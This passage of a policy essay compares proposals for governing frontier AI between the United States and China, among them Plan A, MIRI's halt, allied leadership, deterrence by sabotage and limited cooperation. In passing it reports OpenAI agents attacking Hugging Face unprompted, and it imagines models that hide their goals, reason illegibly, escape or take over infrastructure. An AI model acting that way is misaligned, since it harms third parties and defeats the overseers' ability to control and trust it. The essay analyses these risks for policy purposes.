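China would receive American research and the time to use it. Kokotajlo expects companies in other countries to catch up once the leaders have to publish their work and can no longer use AI to extend their lead. Alexander adds that an enforced tie would suit a country that is losing the race. But China would have to open its laboratories and data centres to Americans and give up the chance to overtake the United States through a secret breakthrough.

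Other countries would join later, with little say over the rules. They would get access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

Both powers would also have to make their new data centres easy to destroy. The world would keep adding compute during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would be faster than the old one. If the total doubled every year, it would be 128 times as large after seven years. Kokotajlo therefore wants any data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it fails. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's machines, or each could build in a third country within its rival's reach, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. An attack on data centres there would be less likely to start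 a world war.

By the mid-2030s under Plan A, most of each country's economy would depend on AI, and its rival would be able to switch much of that AI off. This may be the hardest of the plan's terms to accept.

### MIRI's agreement to stop

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published their draft agreement in November 2025. They write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and that nuclear regulators impose strict rules to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment before building superintelligence. Because regulators don't know how to solve it either, the researchers see prevention as the only acceptable policy.

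The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. Other powerful states could join the council, and as many countries as possible would join the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and might impose sanctions on those that refused to join.

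The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, the same limit as MAGIC's but with no exception for an international laboratory. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need no permission. A single server with eight H100 chips could reach 10^22 operations in about five weeks, so the rules would affect many university groups as well as large companies.

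Better algorithms would weaken the compute limit, as they would MAGIC's, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They describe these restrictions as narrow, but keeping them narrow would be difficult because safety and capability research overlap, as Blomquist and colleagues pointed out. The ban could therefore stop some of the safety research that the halt is meant to allow time for.

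People could keep using existing AI. Coalition authorities would monitor large groups of chips to check that they were running permitted models and not training forbidden ones. The coalition would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, and would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

The halt would last until researchers had solved the critical alignment problems, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections could expose secrets, and the United States would give up its technological lead. They also see some risk that authoritarian governments would abuse the system, though they think this risk is smaller than if AI development continues as it is.

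### A decade or several

| | Plan A | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Companies train stronger models under a rising ceiling | No training above 10^24 operations |
| Duration | About a decade, or longer if alignment remains unsolved | Until superintelligence can be made safe, potentially decades |
| Research | Almost all of it public | Banned if it leads toward superintelligence or weakens verification |
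| End state | Superintelligence around 2040, with help from expert-level AI | No superintelligence until the risks are under control |

The two groups disagree most about whether an agreement would weaken over time. Plan A's supporters think it would. Alexander points out that the Iran nuclear deal was in trouble after barely two years, and that even the long-lived START treaties between Washington and Moscow have now lapsed. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's survey, a member of Plan A's modelling team put the chance that the proposed deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040 at about 50 percent. If that is right, an agreement designed to last several decades would probably fail before it had achieved its purpose.

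This reasoning also counts against one of Plan A's safeguards, which allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Each extra year gives the agreement more time to break down.

Supporters of a longer halt expect conditions for AI development to improve with time. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader pointed to how much Europe has changed since 1926. If the United States and China could become as friendly over the next century as France and Germany are now, the reader argued, they would be much better placed to restart AI development. The same reader proposed destroying the factories and machines that make advanced chips, because governments are better at controlling machinery than ideas. Rebuilding could take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement would not lead straight back to a race.

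One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but raised a problem with secret projects. Under Plan A, the legal projects keep advancing, so a hidden project with 100,000 chips would have trouble overtaking them. If all legal work stops, the same project could gradually take the lead. The reader answered that a secret superintelligence would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could take over robots and data centres that would not exist if work had halted.

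Neither argument settles the matter, but Plan A depends on more things going right. It requires regulators to judge each new method correctly for ten years, while MIRI's agreement mostly requires them to enforce a fixed limit. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the world adopted Plan A. MIRI's plan is simpler and safer for as long as it holds, but it requires a much greater sacrifice in the meantime.

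### Publishing the research

Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Under Plan A, the public could see the code and training methods of every frontier project. Anyone could buy time on the research machines and run experiments on unfinished models. Conversations with customers would take place in separate data centres, and the public would not see them.

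The weights would stay locked away, and not even the companies' own researchers could look at them. To make theft harder, the research data centres could send out only about one megabyte of data a second, all of which would become public. That limit would not be enough by itself, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could be copied out in about 12 days if nothing else was using the connection. Alexander's claim that theft would take decades holds only if models become far larger or if monitors catch nearly all attempts to hide weights in other data.

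The main argument for this openness is that secrecy leads to bad regulation. Today a government that wants to know whether a new method is dangerous has to ask the companies that hope to profit from it. *Total research transparency would be nice*, published on Planned Obsolescence, draws on its writer's months at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, putting written questions to developers about the risks of their systems. The questions had to be obviously connected to those risks, so METR couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the writer compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

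Publication would also make some dangerous research less profitable. Many researchers want models to reason in ordinary language that people can check. A company might gain an advantage by letting its model reason in a form nobody can read, but it would have less reason to try if its competitors could copy the method immediately.

The strongest objection to openness is that rivals and criminals could copy the research too. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates that about 67 percent of progress in algorithms would leak to outsiders under full openness. The figure would be about 47 percent if auditors released only edited reports but researchers could still come and go, and about 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside the data centres and could send nothing out. These are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. Few scientists would agree to live in a sealed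 data centre for years, so the practical choice is probably between 67 and 47 percent.

The leaks matter because more efficient methods could make up for a secret project's shortage of compute. Plan A estimates that such a project would have about one-thirtieth as much compute as the leading laboratories had before the deal. If published methods became 30 times as efficient, it could train models as strong as the best ones from before the deal. Even so, Plan A gives a secret project only about a 10 percent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

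Kokotajlo's team replies that keeping algorithms secret from governments is extremely difficult anyway, and that bad regulation is a bigger danger than secret projects. Its main defence against leaks is to stop companies from discovering dangerous methods. Regulators would steer them toward progress that comes from larger training runs, which a small secret project could not copy. But this defence depends on the regulators, and one of the plan's co-authors reportedly conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress must come from regulation, not transparency. Openness might even speed up research, since many scientists like to publish.

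Another reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that new techniques might make open-weight models dangerous. Anyone can already download these models, and no government can recall the copies. Plan A's controls on chips would limit what a criminal group could do with them, because retraining a large model takes a lot of compute. That protection would weaken if the new techniques needed little compute. An unexpected breakthrough of this kind seems to me the most serious risk in the plan, since nobody could take it back after publication.

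Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, objects that forcing companies to publish algorithms would weaken property rights and the incentive to invest. The scenario doesn't deny that companies would earn less. Its aim is for other companies to catch up, and it argues that several competitors with similar models would be less able to abuse their power than one or two with a large lead.

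Full openness could also discourage safety research. Plan A acknowledges that a company might avoid looking for bad behaviour in its models if it had to publish whatever it found. Publishing edited reports would reduce that problem and some of the leaks, but outsiders would then have to trust the auditors. A reasonable compromise would be to publish most safety evidence while letting both governments delay the release of a dangerous new method. They would have to agree on which methods were dangerous, as they would under Plan A.

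### Shared enterprise or arms control?

The METR employee calls Plan A an arms control deal at its most basic level, and hardlyworking1 uses the same label in *Executive summary*. The label is reasonable because each country would regulate its own companies, inspect the other's data centres and prepare for the other to cheat. They would not jointly own a laboratory or a model. As in nuclear arms control, the leading power would restrain itself to get a deal.

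Kokotajlo accepts part of the comparison but prefers that of the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two countries had been close to enemies, and Soviet spying continued during the war, but their staffs were in constant contact about supplies and plans. He imagines hundreds of Chinese and American officials working together on AI in the same way, instead of signing a treaty and going home.

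Plan A fits that description better than most arms control treaties would, because the two countries would share research, raise the limit on AI capabilities together and give the rest of the world access to the results. Arms control doesn't usually require a country to help its rival build better weapons. But the wartime alliance had a common enemy, and it fell apart soon after that enemy surrendered. Plan A would need both governments to fear uncontrolled AI more than they feared each other, and to keep doing so for a decade while AI made them rich.

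MIRI's agreement is much closer to ordinary arms control, with numerical limits, inspections and penalties for countries that stay out. Its members would share the work of preventing superintelligence, but they would have no joint programme for building AI and no new frontier models to distribute.

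## The case for American or allied leadership

Under both slowdown plans, the United States would give up most of its lead over China. People who want to keep the lead think it would let America slow down safely, because a country that is well ahead can stop to fix a dangerous model without being overtaken. Many of them take the dangers of AI as seriously as Kokotajlo does, but they disagree with him about whether Beijing would keep a deal and how bad it would be for everyone else if it didn't.

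### What a lead would buy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay. He expected AI to match human AI researchers by about 2027 and superintelligence to follow soon after. To show what that might mean in a war, he pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons a few decades more advanced defeated the Iraqi army after a 100-hour ground campaign.

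Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make AI safer. A lead of a year or two would leave time for safety work, while a month or two would leave almost none. Suppose a company finds that its newest model hides its goals, and needs nine months to fix it. With a twelve-month lead, the company can stop to fix the model and still be three months ahead. But if it starts only three months ahead, stopping will put it six months behind, and its managers will be tempted to release the model as it is.

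The political argument is that someone will control advanced AI first, and it should be a government that voters can remove. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it. In another policy statement, Anthropic warns that without accountable government, AI could become a tool for surveillance and repression. This is a good reason to prefer American leadership to Chinese leadership, but only if the checks on power inside the United States survive the same technology.

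A lead could also help in bargaining. Aschenbrenner expected China to negotiate seriously once it saw that it would lose. The United States could then offer it a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules. Salib, who with Goldstein had earlier proposed the joint laboratory, argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He now wants Washington to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, then offer to drop the threat in return for a slowdown on both sides.

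If American companies use a six-month lead for safety work, they can't also use it to deter China or to bargain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) has the best answer to this problem: America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a few months of research. More compute means more AI researchers running more experiments, and more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. The US could therefore give up some months of its lead and keep most of its advantage.

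Parrack considers the serious objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If four American companies split nine units of compute equally and China put its one unit into a single project, each company would have only a little over twice as much as the Chinese project.

### From an essay to government policy

Two weeks before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Amodei (2025) wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the new administration could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". He predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science, and he called for strong export controls.

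The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, that July. In its opening pages, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan recommended more than 90 measures to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and strengthen America's position abroad. Federal agencies would remove rules that held companies back. American firms would sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software to keep them from building on Chinese technology. The government would press allies to match its export controls and look into chips that could report their location.

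America's AI Action Plan turned the argument for leadership into policy but left out much of the safety case for it. The plan recommended research into how models work and tests for national security risks, but it had no equivalent of Aschenbrenner's safety margin and didn't say when the country should use its lead to slow down. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised parts of the plan but asked for more on basic, publicly verifiable standards for managing catastrophic risks.

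Compute became the main concern because China was weakest there. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that leadership in frontier AI would depend on energy, talent and compute, and that China lagged meaningfully only in compute.

American policy is less consistent than talk of dominance suggests. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a new Commerce Department rule that closes a loophole through which Chinese developers rented American compute in overseas data centres. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to five more countries where buyers might divert them to China. Yet the United States still licenses some exports of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China.

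People who want America to lead disagree about whether to sell chips to China. One group would deny China as much compute as possible. The other, which includes Jensen Huang, until recently Nvidia's chief executive, would rather sell to China and keep it dependent on American technology. Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy somewhere between the two. How much chip controls slow China is also disputed, but a government that can't decide whether to withhold chips or sell them will have trouble using them as leverage in negotiations.

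### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make the supply of chips, minerals and energy less dependent on China. India joined in February 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) reported. The EU followed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

The Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined individually at about the same time. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed the coalition, announced that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would sign that week (Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026)). If all five signed, the coalition has at least 20 signatories, counting the United States and the EU.

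Members of the US-led Pax Silica initiative have promised little. NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China* reports that the EU's executive describes the founding declaration as political and non-binding. France and several other states had asked whether joining would weaken the EU's control over its own export rules and its screening of foreign investment.

A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the ten countries proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of advanced AI, cooperation over supplies, secure industrial hubs, and the security of technology.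 The declaration also aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important suppliers, did not sign in San Francisco. The Netherlands does belong to the wider coalition, which helps, but the commitments involved are not binding on the Dutch government.

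The funding is also small. In March 2026 the State Department said it planned to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supplies. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had provided or the department had spent. At the prices Graylin gives, $250 million would pay for about half a percent of a one-gigawatt data centre. The department has also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. AI would help officials decide which shipments to inspect, and companies with trusted status would pass through faster. A working system could make smuggling harder, but Bureaucracy Times found no confirmation by mid-November that the project had started.

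Beijing is wary of Pax Silica. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls it "an exclusive small circle" and accuses its members of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. So far, though, the coalition mostly serves to secure supplies. It could help the United States keep its lead, but its members have no shared AI project and no agreed rule about what any of them may build.

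### An allied project to build frontier AI

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would have the allies do much more together. He starts from the physical size of frontier AI. By 2030, he writes, the largest training run could use 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. The data centre would hold tens of millions of chips and draw five gigawatts. At Graylin's prices it would cost $225 billion to $250 billion, so only the richest companies and states could build one. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on just one to three companies, whereas at least six manufacturers make each of the items that nuclear suppliers control.

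He would build four institutions, all of which use access to chips as the reward for taking part:

- Domestic regulation would cover training runs above about 10^26 operations. Companies would tell the government before starting one and show that it was acceptably safe. They would protect the model from theft, open large data centres to auditors and eventually need permission to release the result.
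- An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would harmonise the national rules and check that countries enforced them. It would also promote research and the sharing of benefits. It could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar exports of advanced chips to countries without certified regulation. It would begin with a registry that gave every such chip a unique number, then add random audits and security features on the chips themselves.
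- An Allied Public-Private Partnership, led by the United States, would train frontier models in heavily guarded facilities. It would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

Some of the checks could be fairly unintrusive. An auditor might send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to return a solution in time might be being used for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use, but not what it was doing.

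Belfield's plan offers China more than present export controls do, at least on paper, because a Chinese government that accepted the agency's safeguards could buy advanced chips. Washington would have to sell them to a rival that passed inspection, which many supporters of an American lead would refuse to do. The allied project would still be ahead, but its lead would be a step toward a wider agreement.

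The plan would also avoid MAGIC's abrupt ban on every other laboratory by absorbing competing projects once the partnership had shown it could work. Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. That seems right for the allies, who would have a voice in it, but a Chinese official might see little difference between an American project and one with British and Japanese partners.

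When Belfield wrote in September 2024, his starting point was President Biden's executive order requiring companies to report large training runs. He expected governments to tighten such rules step by step, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue against an American crash programme to build superintelligence because they expect China would notice it and try to sabotage it. They think this threat could keep the peace, since a country that expects its rivals to ruin any bid for AI dominance has little reason to make one. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

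The threat would rise in steps:

1. Spies find out what a rival is building.
2. Agents sabotage it covertly. Insiders might tamper with training data, or hackers might degrade the training so subtly that the finished model merely disappoints.
3. Cyberattacks openly disable cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres, though the strategy treats this as probably unnecessary.
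5. The attacker threatens things outside AI that its rival values.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that something like this already exists, since data centres are large and easy to damage. To keep it stable, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear to each other and put major data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. Rivals would also need to see enough of each other's work to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI. Alongside deterrence, they want the United States to keep dangerous chips and models away from terrorists and to manufacture more of its own chips and drones. Under this strategy, the United States would stay strong but give up the decisive victory that Aschenbrenner hoped for.

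The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on timing. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack that everybody can recognise. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a government has to strike before superintelligence exists, based on whatever its spies have found. It might miss a project whose progress came from better algorithms on chips it already had, or panic over a harmless one. If AI takes over AI research gradually, there may be no obvious point at which to act.

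Sabotage would often only delay a company's work, which could resume if the company had copies of its model in another data centre. The attacker would then have to attack again or accept the result, while the victim considered how to respond. The threat of sabotage could prevent a war rather than start one only if both governments agreed on what was worth sabotaging and believed that the damage would stop there. Plan A's kill switches rely on the same vulnerability, but their use would be governed by an agreement, which seems safer than leaving each side to guess.

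### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei's reversal on slowing AI is the clearest sign that views are shifting among supporters of American or allied leadership. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies slowed down, and nobody could make them stop. By September, he was calling for a slowdown.

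In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could infect machines across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are good enough for researchers to learn what goes wrong by studying them.

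He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order, and AI training would continue throughout. Companies would give independent evaluators the same continuing access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, bearing in mind how hard compliance would be to verify.

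Amodei's plan is much tougher on China than the word "coordinate" suggests. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that American companies could slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, Amodei warns, China could pull ahead and dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He also wants Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres.

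The chip controls are essential to the plan because the American lead may be too short on its own. Amodei wants a year or two of extra time, but if Graylin is right that the lead is two or three months, the United States could slow down by only that much before China caught up. The rest has to come from slowing China, through either an agreement or a shortage of chips. Rhodium Group likewise concludes that anyone who thinks self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits must also want China to slow down in parallel.

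In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and still wanted to combine talks with China with export controls.

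Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Despite their support, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the AI industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Dario Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it down. The suspicion is fair, but a rule that binds the leader as tightly as its competitors would still be worth having. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

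Others, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Amodei had conceded too much. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that America would lose its edge under a moratorium. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) accepts that America could slow down but says it must get restraint from China in return.

### The entente and its critics

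Amodei had described his broader strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would secure the chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and limit its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As the coalition grew, its remaining opponents would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

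Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that the entente would win nothing by building AGI first if it couldn't control what it had built, so a race to AGI was a suicide race, whoever was ahead. He proposed that the United States and China each set safety standards that would stop their own companies from building uncontrollable systems, while allowing AI tools for medicine, science and industry. Neither would have to trust the other before starting, because losing control to a machine would be as bad for the Communist Party as for anyone. The two could then press other countries to adopt similar standards.

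Amodei answers that developers can make AI safe if they have enough time, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his 2026 essays he accepts much of Tegmark's point about speed, but he doesn't accept that China would restrain itself. The evidence so far favours Amodei on China, since neither the American nor the Chinese government has ordered its companies to stop short of AGI. But Tegmark's main objection applies whatever China does. If nobody can control superintelligence, a democratic lead only determines which country loses control first. The Hugging Face attack suggests that American companies have not solved the problem of control.

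Critics also expect a bid for dominance to provoke the resistance it is supposed to overcome. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's approach risks a conflict with China and undermines work on global AI safety. FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned in 2025 that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States can't simply stop, cites this warning.

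Bauschard also asks what the lead would be in, since a country could have the best model and still lack the factories, minerals and trained soldiers to build and operate drones that use it. This equally weakens the claim that a small Chinese lead would mean military domination and the hope that a small American lead would prevent it.

China's reaction to Amodei's September essay gives the critics some support. The commerce ministry called the essay proof of American "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) saw the same aim of widening the lead in Johnson's opposition to a moratorium.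 If Beijing sees proposals to slow down and to race as the same policy, Washington gains little diplomatic goodwill from restraint.

Supporters of leadership can reply that China was pursuing its own chips and frontier models anyway, and that giving up the American lead would not make it stop. That is probably true, but pressure could still affect how fast China moves and how many risks it takes. Salib's proposal answers this objection better than the entente does, because Beijing would know what it could get in return for slowing down. The threat would have to be strong enough to make China negotiate, but not so strong that China decides it has to act first.

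## The case for limited cooperation between rivals, and what has been agreed

A country that wants to stay ahead in AI can still want its rival to warn it when something goes wrong. Limited cooperation would cover only dangers to both the United States and China. Unlike a slowdown, it would not limit the models either country could train, so neither would have to give up a lead or open its data centres to the other.

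The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University gives two examples of such dangers. A government might mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. AI could also help small groups, or even individuals, misuse biology in ways that once required an advanced state laboratory. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation on AI safety should exist alongside competition.

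If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the American or Chinese government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) attributes this warning to experts from both countries whose meetings help inform official talks. Their proposals, listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, include putting nuclear systems off limits, keeping humans in control of consequential cyberattacks and setting up a hotline.

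None of this helps much if the speed of AI development is the main danger, as Kokotajlo believes. Washington could use a hotline to tell Beijing that an American model had escaped, but the company that built the model could still start training a stronger one the next day.

### Which safety research rivals can share

Some safety research would also help a rival build better AI or learn secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for the topics where that risk is lowest. One precedent they cite is the United States giving the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing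 weapons secrets.

For each topic, Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks:

- The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It could expose other sensitive information, such as how a country protects its digital infrastructure.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

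They then judge four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | What rivals might work on | Main risks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm claims, such as how much compute a training run used | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a backdoor could help a cheater pass | Easier to share |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident, reporting rules, safety frameworks, standards for protecting model weights, joint reviews of research | A country could slant the standards in its own favour | Easier to share |
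| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | A partner could misuse them or tamper with them | Harder to share |
| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Tests involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons could leak sensitive knowledge | Harder to share |

Verification scores well as an area for cooperation because it mostly confirms what a country has already declared. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the others would see. AI inspectors could work within similar limits. The two countries could develop the verification tools in public and pay outsiders to find flaws, to guard against backdoors. Protocols are even easier to cooperate on, since they mostly write down what both sides already know.

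Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of cooperating on each topic but leave the benefits to later research. A topic could therefore pass their test just because it is unimportant. Incident reporting looks both low-risk and useful, because a common definition of an incident would reveal almost nothing and no warning system can work well without one.

The verdict on evaluations is awkward for the two governments, because American officials want to discuss evaluations. The governments could avoid part of the problem by comparing methods without sharing the content of their tests. For example, officials could explain how much testing they expect before a company releases a model, but keep their test questions about pathogens to themselves.

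Scientists in rival countries cooperate far more than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author.

### Two agendas for the talks

In a July 2026 Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued for keeping official talks modest. Government experts from both countries would meet often to compare how they handle a few technical risks, such as models that help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would discuss how to test models before release, make them do what users intend, and keep them inside safe environments.

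Each government would adopt the safeguards it thought worth having, whatever the other did, so these meetings would not be negotiations. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. The two sides could discuss how to make open-weight models more secure, but the United States would not press China to stop publishing them. MacCarthy and Schonander think even people who want tighter chip controls could support talks like these, since neither country would be making concessions.

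Some safeguards, such as delaying a powerful model, are worth having only if the rival adopts them too, and parallel action can't solve that problem.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wanted the talks to address it. Before the September meetings, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), it proposed five results:

1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
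2. a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing frontier development;
3. a regular working group on slowing down, with a date for its next meeting;
4. a joint declaration that both sides should publish their research on alignment and on controlling models;
5. a joint statement by Trump and Xi about the risk of losing control of AI.

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, in a post that many observers read as China's conditions for talks. CCTV called for separating real threats from technological competition, and wanted the United States to prove first, with third-party audits, that any rules bound its own companies.

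The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met this second condition. The government had already restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. This assessment seems generous, because a Chinese official might not be convinced by one state's future law and a federal framework whose text is secret.

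The think tank makes a better case for publishing alignment research. It argues that America might gain from publishing even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers could use the results to make their widely downloaded models safer. This would require no inspection, though the overlap between alignment and capability research would remain a problem.

### From Geneva to New York

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the discussion drifted into politics and trade as a result, and they want both countries to send senior officials and experts together next time.

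The two governments also disagreed about the purpose of the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. Better-matched delegations would help, but the two sides might still disagree about what the talks are for.

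In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Bucknall and colleagues describe the understanding as also keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, but the quoted wording covers only the decision to use the weapons. It would therefore allow either country to use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, as long as a person decided what to do.

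MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made this promise in exchange for the other's. Each country already wanted humans to make the decision, and diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce it. MacCarthy and Schonander see this as a model for future understandings. It is a good way to record what both governments already agree on, but it is little evidence of whether either would accept a limit it disliked.

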